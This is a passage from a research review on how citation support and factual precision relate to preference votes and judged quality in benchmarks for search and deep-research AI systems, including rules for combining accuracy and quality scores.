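For a random sample of 3,000 votes, OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether each cited source supported what the answer said about it. Zhao and colleagues then fitted the same kind of model as Search Arena's, but combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one group.

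| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | (merged with irrelevant) |

The researchers who voted in SciArena favoured answers with more supporting citations and disfavoured answers with more unsupportive ones, whereas Search Arena's voters favoured answers with more of either. This change of sign for unsupportive citations is more informative than the smaller size of SciArena's coefficients. The two models in each SciArena comparison worked from the same papers and wrote in the same format, so their answers probably differed less in length and number of citations. That could shrink the coefficients for both, even if SciArena's voters had the same tastes as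 Search Arena's. Chance is an unlikely reason for the change of sign, because with 3,000 votes the standard error could be as small as 0.04.

Length can't explain the negative coefficient either. SciArena's voters also favored longer answers, so if longer answers contain more citations of every kind, leaving length out would raise the coefficient and understate the penalty. The merged category is a bigger obstacle to comparing the two sites, because researchers may penalize contradictions heavily and ignore irrelevant citations.

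The researchers also may not have read the sources. A model that has misunderstood the question may write a poor answer and cite the wrong papers. An expert would vote against that answer without opening any of the papers, and the regression would still show a penalty for bad citations.

### Varied citations and missing references

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They included only pairs with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. Instead of checking whether citations supported the claims, they measured how many there were and how varied. Their measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

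diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper eight times has a diversity of 0, and one that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some quantities can vary between groups. It allowed for the strength of the AI model behind each answer and for differences between subjects and question types. It also included answer length and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

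The table shows results for people and for four model judges that Hou and colleagues ran on the same pairs. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
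| Citation diversity | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Number of citations | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Unique content | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

People therefore preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations, but the two analyses measure different things. Suppose one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers three times each. Both have a diversity of 2, but the second has 12 citations instead of four. When diversity stays the same, a higher count largely means repeating the same sources. The negative effect may show that researchers dislike that repetition, and it doesn't mean that citing an additional paper would reduce an answer's votes.

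The effects on people are small. The 95% confidence interval for diversity runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points, barely excluding zero. The interval for the number of citations runs from −5.3 to −1.8.

Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with votes from 31 annotators who had doctoral-level training. Only 169 comparisons met their criteria. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. Some answers had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited in the text. A one-standard-deviation lead in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points.

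The estimates are rough because there were so few comparisons. The interval runs from −17.0 to −3.2 points for mismatches and from −12.9 to almost zero for the number of citations. The same two models also wrote every pair of answers, and the analysis didn't include a term for which model wrote which. If people preferred one model for its clearer explanations, and that model also wrote longer answers with tidier references, the analysis would attribute the preference to length and references. Length had an effect of 21.4 points here and no detectable effect on SciArena, which suggests that such differences between models matter.

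Readers can also spot a mismatch without opening a source. Those who penalize it are reading the references with some care, but they may not be checking whether a paper supports a claim.

The model judges differed from people and from one another. Three of the four strongly favoured longer answers on SciArena, while Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a judge, did not. The number of citations affected Skywork's choices far more than people's. On ResearchQA, mismatched references had no detectable effect on any of the four. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their SciArena decisions unchanged.

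The comparison between people and models is unfair because the human voters could open the sources, while the model judges saw only the answers. Hou and colleagues therefore also altered the reference lists. Wrong years or scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose an answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges.

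These judges, like the newer ones that marked down invented references in earlier tests, react to how a reference looks, but they probably weren't judging whether it was valid. Random wrong years in the past lowered their preference more than future years did, although a future publication date is the more obvious mistake. The swapped addresses would have been the most serious problem for a reader trying to check a claim.

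### Why the results differ

The results differ most clearly for unsupportive citations, which were associated with more votes on Search Arena and fewer on SciArena. The two sites differ in several ways at once.

Expertise may explain the difference between votes on SciArena and Search Arena. A researcher may know a cited paper or notice that its title has nothing to do with the claim. Search Arena was open to anyone, and people who ask about an unfamiliar subject may struggle to notice a wrong reference. Training and motivation could have a similar effect, since SciArena's voters had an hour of training and most Search Arena users just wanted an answer.

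Search Arena's references were clickable too, so the important difference is probably how often people used the sources rather than whether they had access to them. Neither analysis reports how often voters opened a source. If Search Arena's users resembled Ding and colleagues' participants, they looked at the citations in about one answer in ten. Even a heavy penalty for each bad citation they found would then barely affect the average.

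The questions also differed in how much they called for citations. Somebody who asks for the main challenges in RNA research wants to know which papers to read, so a wrong citation damages the answer, while somebody who wants help with a laptop may not need any citations. Search Arena's votes fit this, since the number of citations affected them most when users asked for analysis and had no significant effect when users asked for practical guidance.

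Length could explain much of Search Arena's positive coefficient for irrelevant citations, but not SciArena's negative one. The opposite results may also be partly due to differences in labelling. Search Arena's model compared each claim with a whole web page, while SciArena's compared each cited source with everything the answer said about it, so the same citation could receive different labels.

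The most likely explanation is that length and the reassuring look of references both help answers win votes on Search Arena, where few people check the sources, while SciArena's voters know enough to notice when an answer misuses the literature. The experiments on trust support the claim that references reassure people, but the claim about expertise rests on a comparison between two sites that differ in almost everything else.

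### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could do some of the work without new votes, since both teams have released their data. They could add length and the number of claims to Search Arena's citation model. Length would be the main explanation if the coefficient for irrelevant citations fell to zero, but not if it stayed near 0.27. They could also label both sets of answers with the same model and the same three categories to see whether SciArena's penalty applies to irrelevant citations or only to contradictions. Finally, they could fit the citation model to Search Arena's research questions alone. If the coefficient turned negative, the type of question would matter more than who was voting.

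Separating the effect of voters' expertise from the effect of checking sources requires an experiment. Researchers could make several copies of one answer that differ only in whether the links lead to supporting pages, irrelevant pages or nowhere. Specialists and non-specialists would vote on pairs of these copies, and the site would record which links they opened. Half of each group would see the relevant passage from the source beside each claim.

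If non-specialists began to penalize irrelevant citations once they could see the cited passages, the effort of checking would explain why they hadn't before. If they still didn't, either they couldn't judge whether the passages supported the text or they didn't care. If specialists penalized irrelevant citations without opening them, they would be relying on their knowledge of the subject. And if people preferred a text with irrelevant links to the same text without links, the presence of references would be enough to win votes.

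Such an experiment would be feasible if the effects are as large as Search Arena's. Researchers would need about 400 votes per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 57% to 43% preference. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.8 points that Hou and colleagues found for diversity would take about 6,000 votes.

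## Benchmarks that score the same answers both ways

Some benchmarks give every answer both a quality score and a claim-level score, whereas the studies of votes added a claim check to preferences that people had already given. The two scores show whether the systems with the best-rated answers also have the best-supported claims. Language models usually assign both scores, and people judge only a sample of the answers.

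### Reasoning models that won with less precise answers

Before training their own model, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on six sets of questions. They used VeriScore to check the claims and GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each pair. The table shows how far each reasoning model's factual precision (in percentage points) and detail level (in supported claims) were above or below its partner's, and how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

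| Questions | QwQ: precision | QwQ: detail level | QwQ: win rate | R1: precision | R1: detail level | R1: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | −16.9 | +9.0 | 69.4% | −9.7 | −1.0 | 57.4% |
| FAVA | −13.5 | +8.8 | 65.5% | −12.2 | −4.4 | 52.6% |
| AlpacaFact | −12.6 | +8.9 | 71.1% | −11.4 | −5.2 | 50.9% |
| Biographies | −11.0 | +0.6 | 51.2% | −8.0 | −5.0 | 60.3% |
| Factory-Hard | −8.7 | −0.1 | 75.7% | −7.5 | −2.9 | 54.1% |
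| FactBench-Hard | −16.1 | +5.4 | 75.4% | −12.8 | −3.7 | 54.7% |
| Average | −13.1 | +5.4 | 68.0% | −10.3 | −3.7 | 55.0% |

Average precision was 38.3% for QwQ compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5, and 44.7% for R1 compared with 55.0% for V3. In all 12 comparisons, the reasoning model was less precise but still won more than half the time, although a win rate like 50.9% is practically a draw.

QwQ may have earned some of its wins by giving more detail, since it averaged 27.3 supported claims per answer and Qwen 2.5 averaged 21.9. But detail doesn't fully explain those wins, because QwQ's win rate was highest on Factory-Hard, where its answers and Qwen 2.5's were almost equally detailed. Detail can't explain R1's wins, because R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3 on every set.

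A judge that doesn't check claims can't tell supported detail from unsupported detail, so the total number of claims may matter more to its verdict than the number of supported ones. Dividing detail level by precision gives roughly 70 claims per answer for QwQ against 42 for Qwen 2.5, and 59 for R1 against 55 for V3. But on biographies QwQ also made far more claims than Qwen 2.5 and won only 51.2% of the time, so GPT-4o must have responded to other qualities too.

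The prompt asked GPT-4o which answer followed the instructions better, and GPT-4o had no evidence to check the claims against. Under similar conditions in the test by Findeis and colleagues, it often chose the text with planted errors. VeriScore is strict with explanations, so it would exaggerate the loss of precision if reasoning models explain more. But reasoning models also lost 8 to 11 points on biographies, which consist mostly of simple facts.

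Chen and colleagues used no human judges, so the results show a model's preference for less precise text, which readers may not share. The four models also date from late 2024 and early 2025.

### Report quality and citation support

Benchmarks for deep research agents separate quality from factual support more explicitly. These agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with references. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives them 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. It scores quality with a method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation).

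1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides how much comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should each count for the task. It does this several times, and the benchmark averages the weights.
2. The judge writes detailed criteria for each of the four qualities and weights those too.
3. After software has cleaned up the citation formatting, the judge scores the report and a reference report on every criterion.
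4. The weighted scores add up to a total S for each report, and the final score is RACE = 100 × S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference)).

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one with half the reference's total scores 33. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give every report a high score when it graded them one at a time. The references came from Gemini Deep Research, the top-ranked agent at the time, and the judge was also a Gemini model, so the method may favour Gemini's style.

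The second method, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), uses a smaller Gemini model to list each statement in a report with the web address cited for it. The model merges duplicates, reads the text of each page and decides whether the page supports the statement. "Citation accuracy" is the share of these statement-address pairs that are supported, which is the same measure as citation precision. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per report, so it resembles the detail level. Statements without a citation don't affect either score.

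RACE scores four qualities, none of which is accuracy, and its judge doesn't open the sources. The design doesn't make the two scores agree, and the systems rank differently on them. The table shows seven of the 16 systems.

| System | RACE | Citation precision | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | **48.9** | 81.4% | **111.2** |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
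| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | **94.0%** | 9.8 |

Across the 16 systems, RACE scores had a correlation of −0.26 with citation precision, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation precision and the lowest RACE score. Grok and Sonar Reasoning Pro had equal RACE scores, but Grok's citations supported the statements they were attached to more than twice as often.

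The correlation with effective citations is 0.67, so systems that wrote better-rated reports tended to provide more supported statements. However, a larger share of their citations was unsound. Length alone could produce this pattern, as with the votes on Search Arena. *AgentDisCo* (2026) lists another example, Doubao Research, with a RACE score of 44.3 and 52.6 effective citations per report but a citation precision of only 52.9%.

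*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adopted both RACE and FACT for a later benchmark. The AgentDisCo evaluation kept RACE but dropped FACT because many cited pages go offline, so checking the same report a year later could produce a different score.

### The same products in three benchmarks

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 65 open questions about AI research. Its quality score is the weighted share of expert-written points that a report covers, so unlike F1@K it can detect when a report omits something important. *DRBench* (2025) takes this further by planting known facts and irrelevant distractors in the files of fictional companies. It scores recall of those facts separately from factual support and report quality.

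In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate reports on 100 queries for overall quality and four narrower qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4o also checked whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for. Three products appear in this benchmark as well as in ResearcherBench and DeepResearch Bench.

| Product | DeepResearch Bench: quality | Citation precision | ResearcherBench: quality | Citation precision | Fan and colleagues: quality | Citation precision |
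|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 47.0 | 78.0% | **70.3** | 84% | **3.28** | **71%** |
| Gemini | **48.9** | 81.4% | 69.3 | **86%** | 2.93 | 55% |
| Perplexity | 42.3 | **90.2%** | 48.0 | 85% | 3.07 | 56% |

Perplexity had the lowest quality and the highest citation precision in DeepResearch Bench. In ResearcherBench, its quality was far below that of the other two products, but all three had almost equal citation precision. In the study by Fan and colleagues, OpenAI led the three on both scores. That study also included Qwen, which had the highest quality overall, 3.54, and a citation precision of 69%. The two systems with the highest quality therefore also had the highest citation precision.

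The companies updated their products between these tests, and the questions differed, but part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks define support. Fan and colleagues give a citation 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, and the precision in the table counts only full support. Subtracting the average score from this precision gives the share of citations with no support, which was 22% for OpenAI, 14% for both Perplexity and Qwen, and 9% for Gemini. Gemini had the lowest share of fully supported citations and also the lowest share of unsupported ones. A yes-or-no check like FACT's has to count partly supported citations as either supported or unsupported, and that choice could change how the systems rank.

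The comparison also depends on which aspect of quality is scored. In the same study, Gemini and Perplexity had the clearest reports, ahead of OpenAI and Qwen, although the highest and lowest clarity scores were only 0.17 apart. Clarity ranked the systems in almost the reverse order of full citation support, while overall quality ranked them in nearly the same order as citation support. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the team refined the judge's prompts on Qwen's reports until the scores matched those of human experts. This may have raised Qwen's quality score.

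Citation precision also ignores claims that have no citation. ResearcherBench adds a "groundedness" score, the share of all claims that have a citation, whether or not the citation supports the claim. Groundedness was 34% for OpenAI's reports and 59% for Gemini's. Multiplying groundedness by citation precision gives an approximate citation recall of 29% for OpenAI and 51% for Gemini. The two had almost the same quality score.

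Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro had the highest groundedness, 68%, but middling quality. Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that groundedness and quality were largely unrelated, and the correlation across their seven systems is only 0.16. They suggest that good answers to open research questions depend on reasoning that isn't found on any single page. An original argument can reasonably lack a source, but the score covers factual claims, which a reader can't easily check without one.

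### Systems from 2026

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current systems, whose scores for evidence and good writing largely agree. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 1,099 human-reviewed criteria. GPT-5.5 applies some criteria to one report at a time and others to pairs of reports. Evidence and how well a report responds to the request each count for 30% of the total score, and insight and readability each count for 20%.

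| System (model) | Evidence | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | **86.1** | 72.4 | **83.1** |
| LongCat-DeepResearch (LongCat) | 83.6 | 66.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.6 | **74.5** | 78.9 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.6 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.9 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.1 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
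| DuMate Deep Research (undisclosed) | 50.2 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.1 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.6 | 12.4 | 38.5 |

The evidence and readability scores have a correlation of 0.90. The rankings differ mainly for Kimi, which is third for evidence and first for readability, and Claude, which is fourth for evidence and sixth for readability. Meituan, which makes LongCat, helped run the benchmark, so LongCat's second place deserves some caution.

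Better systems may do both things well, and these nine range from very good to poor. But the evidence score is also a different kind of measurement from FACT's. A model judge rates how good the sources are and how well they support the report. It can request a check of a few important claims, but nobody lists and checks all the claims. The same judge also rates readability, so a good impression of a report could raise both scores. Similarly, workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors in texts they disliked for another reason.

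The evidence score also agreed least with a human reviewer, who compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them. The benchmark's overall verdict matched the reviewer's on 69 pairs (86%), while its verdict on readability matched on 68% and its verdict on evidence on only 59%.

In another test, the researchers had a model change reports to make them better, worse or different but equally good, and people confirmed the results. The benchmark, this time with a DeepSeek model as the judge, correctly classified 21 of 25 readability changes but only 8 of 18 evidence changes. Random guessing among the three options would get about six of the 18 right.

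Checking sources changed some scores. A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different technology. After the check, the judge lowered the report's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5. Yet the judge's overall verdict matched the reviewer's on 69 of the 80 pairs with or without the source checks. When GPT-5.5 was just asked which full report was better, its choice matched the reviewer's on 67 pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agreement with a reader's overall preference is therefore a poor test of whether a benchmark detects unsupported claims.

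### What happens to citations in a revision

Comparing an agent's report with its own revision isolates the effect of presentation better than comparing reports from different systems, which differ in other ways too. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five research agents answer questions from three earlier benchmarks and then revise their reports. In one condition, they asked the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it. In another, they asked for a change of format, such as adding bullet points or a summary.

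A model judge scored presentation with ten yes-or-no questions. An adapted version of VeriScore measured the share of cited claims that their sources supported. For the four agents that cite sources, the table averages the changes in percentage points over the three sets of questions.

| Agent | Self-reflection: presentation | Self-reflection: citation support | Format request: presentation | Format request: citation support |
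|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | +1.5 | −6.6 | +0.5 | −14.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | +4.4 | −61.3 | −6.2 | −33.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | −0.1 | −5.5 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| DR Tulu | −1.4 | −4.1 | −0.8 | −2.3 |

After a reflection step, the presentation of Sonar's reports improved, but their citation support fell from about 75% to 13%. The scores alone don't show whether Sonar changed the claims, replaced the sources or attached the links to the wrong sentences. OpenAI's agent made 98.5% of the requested formatting changes and kept its presentation score, but its citation support fell by 14 points, which a user checking only for those changes would have missed.

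The researchers also asked for missing content. Across three kinds of request, three sets of questions and four agents, citation support fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. Many of the declines are only a few points, but such a consistent direction is hard to attribute to chance. Coverage of the points that a good report should include usually fell too. But when LangChain's agent reflected on its work, its coverage rose by 3.6 points while its citation support fell by 5.5, so a benchmark that scored only content would have recorded an improvement.

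### Citation scores and expert preference

The quality scores so far have mostly come from models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang et al.) instead compares scores from a benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, with experts' preferences. The benchmark asks computer science research questions and averages four scores, each from a model judge. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that a report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. The other two are citation precision and citation recall.

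Five experts read three reports at a time and ranked them, with ties allowed, which took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings covered 600 pairs of reports from six systems, and two experts judged each pair. The table shows how often each benchmark score matched an expert's verdict. For comparison, the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time.

| Benchmark score | All pairs | Pairs where the experts agreed |
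|---|---|---|
| Overall | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Answer recall | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Answer relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

A random choice between the first report, the second and a tie would match the experts' preference a third of the time, so citation scores track that preference, but loosely. Their agreement with the experts improves most when the analysis leaves out pairs the experts disagreed on. On the remaining pairs, citation scores predict the preferred report slightly better than answer recall does.

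Two smaller tests gave a similar result. In the first, experts chose questions close to their own field, and in the second, they wrote questions about subjects they knew very well. Kendall's tau-b is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Citation scores had a tau-b with preference of 0.31 to 0.38 in the first test and 0.22 to 0.29 in the second. Answer recall and relevance had a tau-b with preference between −0.02 and 0.09.

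The experts in these two tests had checked several claims against the cited evidence just before they ranked the reports, which may have made them care more about citations than an ordinary reader would. But they had also marked irrelevant passages and rated coverage, and the benchmark's scores for those qualities still didn't predict their preferences. The tests covered only 60 and 75 pairs, so moderate differences between their results could be due to chance. One such difference is that the overall score's agreement with experts fell from 65.0% to 57.3% on the questions they knew best. Hwang and colleagues infer from this fall that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

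The experts also valued different qualities. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. With only five experts, the average link between citations and preference depends heavily on who took part.

Part of the weakness is in the citation scores themselves. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims from the reports. They agreed with the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on whether the citations fully supported a claim 69% of the time, and the judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. This means the judge accepted about 26% of the claims when the researchers didn't, and rejected about 5% when the researchers accepted them, which would make its citation recall about 22 points too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judges whether claims are supported in FACT, so DeepResearch Bench's citation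 precision may be too high as well.

### Why averages agree when single judgements don't

For ScholarQA-CS2, the overall score agreed with expert preference better for whole systems (tau-b of 0.40) than for single reports (0.25). The contrast is sharper in DeepResearch Bench, where experts scored reports from four agents on 50 of the tasks. The agents' average RACE scores correlated at 0.995 with their average expert scores, but the average correlation within single tasks was only 0.60, even after Du and colleagues removed the tasks on which experts disagreed most. For a judge with a simple prompt instead of RACE, the correlations were 0.989 and 0.40.

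Averaging explains most of this. Suppose that a benchmark's score for an answer is the system's usual level plus an error, and that the same is true of the expert's score, with a separate error. If V is the variance between systems and N is the variance of the errors, the correlation for single answers is r₁ = V / (V + N). Averaging n answers per system leaves V unchanged but reduces the error variance to N/n, so the correlation becomes

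rₙ = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁)

With 50 tasks, an r₁ of 0.60 becomes 0.99, and an r₁ of 0.40 becomes 0.97. These are close to the measured values, although four agents are too few for a precise test. The simple judge matched the experts' choice on only 59% of pairs of reports, but its average scores ranked the agents almost as well as RACE's did.

System averages can agree even when the two scores measure different things. If stronger systems write more clearly and also cite more carefully, their clarity and citation scores will rise together. That agreement wouldn't show which of two reports on the same question has the better citations.

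Averaging also can't remove an error that affects all of a system's answers. The experts ranked Elicit, a research assistant, fifth of the six systems, while ScholarQA-CS2 ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues suspect they caused this disagreement by converting every report to one format, which may have damaged Elicit's reports. Without Elicit, the tau-b for systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

Averaging helps least when systems are similar, because V is then small. If r₁ is 0.01, even averaging 100 answers per system raises the correlation only to 0.50. In the same study, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7% of the pairs from a strong and a weak system, but on only 43.4% of the pairs from the two best systems.

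## Rules for combining factual accuracy and quality in one score

A benchmark can publish accuracy and quality scores side by side and let readers compare them, but anyone who has to choose one answer, rank systems or train a model needs a rule for when the two scores conflict. Most rules belong to one of four families. In the formulas below, P is an answer's factual precision, Q is its overall rating from 0 to 1, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and t is a minimum standard.

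- Weighted average: wP + (1 − w)Q
- Product: P × Q
- Threshold: rank answers by Q, but only those with P of at least t
- Separate reporting: publish P and Q side by side

The table applies these rules to the three invented biographies of a minor painter. A is brief and fully supported, B is detailed and popular but 12 of its 40 claims are unsupported, and C is accurate but mostly about something else.

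| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, w = 0.4 | 0.76 | **0.82** | 0.68 | B |
| Average, w = 0.5 | **0.80** | **0.80** | 0.73 | A and B tie |
| Average, w = 0.6 | **0.84** | 0.78 | 0.78 | A |
| Product | 0.60 | **0.63** | 0.48 | B |
| Threshold, t = 0.9 | **0.6** | Excluded | 0.5 | A |
| Separate reporting (P, Q) | 1.00, 0.6 | 0.70, 0.9 | 0.96, 0.5 | A or B |

A beats C on both scores, so C can't come first under any of these rules. The rules differ only in whether they put A or B first, since A leads by 0.30 on precision and B leads by 0.30 on the rating.

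### The price of an unsupported claim

In a weighted average, the weight w on P determines how much an unsupported claim lowers the score. If an answer has T claims, each unsupported one lowers P by 1/T, which lowers the average as much as a drop of w / ((1 − w)T) in the rating would. At equal weights, each of B's 12 unsupported claims is equivalent to a loss of 0.025 rating points. Together they equal a loss of 0.30, which is exactly B's lead in the rating, so A and B tie. The equivalent loss falls to 0.20 when w is 0.4, so B wins, and rises to 0.45 when w is 0.6, so A wins.

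How much an error should lower the score depends on what the answer is for. A wrong exhibition date matters little to someone reading about the painter out of curiosity, who may well prefer B. A curator writing a catalogue would have to check all 40 of B's claims before printing any of them, and could save a lot of work by starting from A. Votes can't determine the right penalty for both readers, because each vote reflects what that voter wanted and only the errors that voter noticed.

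The penalty for an unsupported claim also depends on the answer's length. At equal weights, one such claim lowers the score by 0.025 rating points in an answer with 40 claims but by 0.1 in an answer with ten. Yet a wrong dose is just as dangerous when more correct sentences surround it. A fixed deduction for each unsupported claim would avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to choose its size.

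Multiplying the two scores suits cases where an answer should get credit for its quality only in proportion to the share of its claims that are supported. The product differs most from the average when one score is very low. An answer with a rating of 0.9 and no supported claims gets 0.45 from an equal-weight average and 0 from the product. B leads only narrowly under the product. A would win if two more of B's claims turned out to be unsupported, and a recent checker's average error on a single biography, about eight points, is equivalent to three of B's claims.

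The results of both rules also depend on how researchers convert ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the raters gave A 3.4 and B 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives the ratings in the table. Dividing by 5 instead gives 0.68 and 0.92, and A then wins under both the product (0.68 to 0.64) and the equal-weight average (0.84 to 0.81).

With a threshold, no amount of quality makes up for accuracy below the cut-off, and further accuracy above it doesn't raise the score. This makes sense if an answer with too many errors is unusable, but the cut-off is abrupt. With t at 0.9, an answer with 36 supported claims out of 40 passes and one with 35 fails. For answers far from the cut-off, though, a threshold can be less sensitive than an average to mistakes in checking claims. If a third of B's rejected claims were really supported, as the audit of VeriScore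 suggests is possible, B's precision would be 0.80. B would still fail the threshold, but it would win the equal-weight average by 0.85 to 0.80.

The choice of rule also changes which real system ranks first. One example uses seven of the agents in DeepResearch Bench, with RACE as the quality score and citation precision as the accuracy score. An equal-weight average puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, the product puts Gemini Deep Research first, and a threshold of 90% citation precision leaves Perplexity Deep Research first. The average favours Claude partly because citation precision varies far more among these agents than RACE does, and so largely determines the ranking despite the equal weights.

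Small changes in the weights may make little difference. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) scores answers on seven qualities and gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of the others. Switching to equal weights changed the measured difference between systems from 0.103 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the original weights were already nearly equal, since numerical accuracy had 16.7% of the total, compared with 14.3% under equal weighting.

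### Claim scores that count what is missing

The result also depends on which accuracy score the rule uses. If F1@20 replaces factual precision, B beats A on both scores, and both the product and the equal-weight average rank the answers B, C, A. But C's off-topic claims still raise its F1@20. Two methods from 2026 instead compare each answer with a list of facts it should contain.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight those facts by importance.

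1. A search retrieves documents about the question, and a model extracts facts from them. Software merges near-duplicates.
2. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
3. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to give the fact's importance.
4. A model decides which of the facts the answer covers. Weighted recall is the importance of the covered facts divided by the importance of all the facts.

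Suppose the list for Mary I of England has three facts: that she became queen (importance 2), how she got back into the line of succession (1.75), and that she played the virginals (0.5). A biography that omits only the virginals has a weighted recall of 3.75 / 4.25, or 0.88. One that omits only her return to the succession scores 0.59. Without the weights, both would score 0.67.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, factual questions from the LongFact set, and more varied requests from the LongForm set. The table gives precision and unweighted recall, in percent, for four of the models.

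| Model | Biographies: precision | Recall | LongFact: precision | Recall | LongForm: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | **8.5** |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | **38.6** | 42.6 | **33.4** | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | **14.1** | **10.9** | 28.6 | **44.4** | 24.5 | 8.3 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Writing more brought little benefit on LongFact. Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

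The models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list, so unweighted recall may make their omissions look worse than they are. That comparison depends on a model's ratings of importance, which the paper doesn't check against people's ratings. The precision figures also look too low to be explained by the models' errors alone. For the same 183 people, FActScore's annotators had found more than half of ChatGPT's claims supported. In this paper, a claim counts as supported only if the few retrieved documents back it. The reference list also leaves out any important fact that those documents omit.

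### Lists, sequences and contradictions in GAMUT

A flat list of required facts doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two good answers can name different dishes. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) allow for this in GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. Each question has a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, which a model drafted from web sources and people revised.

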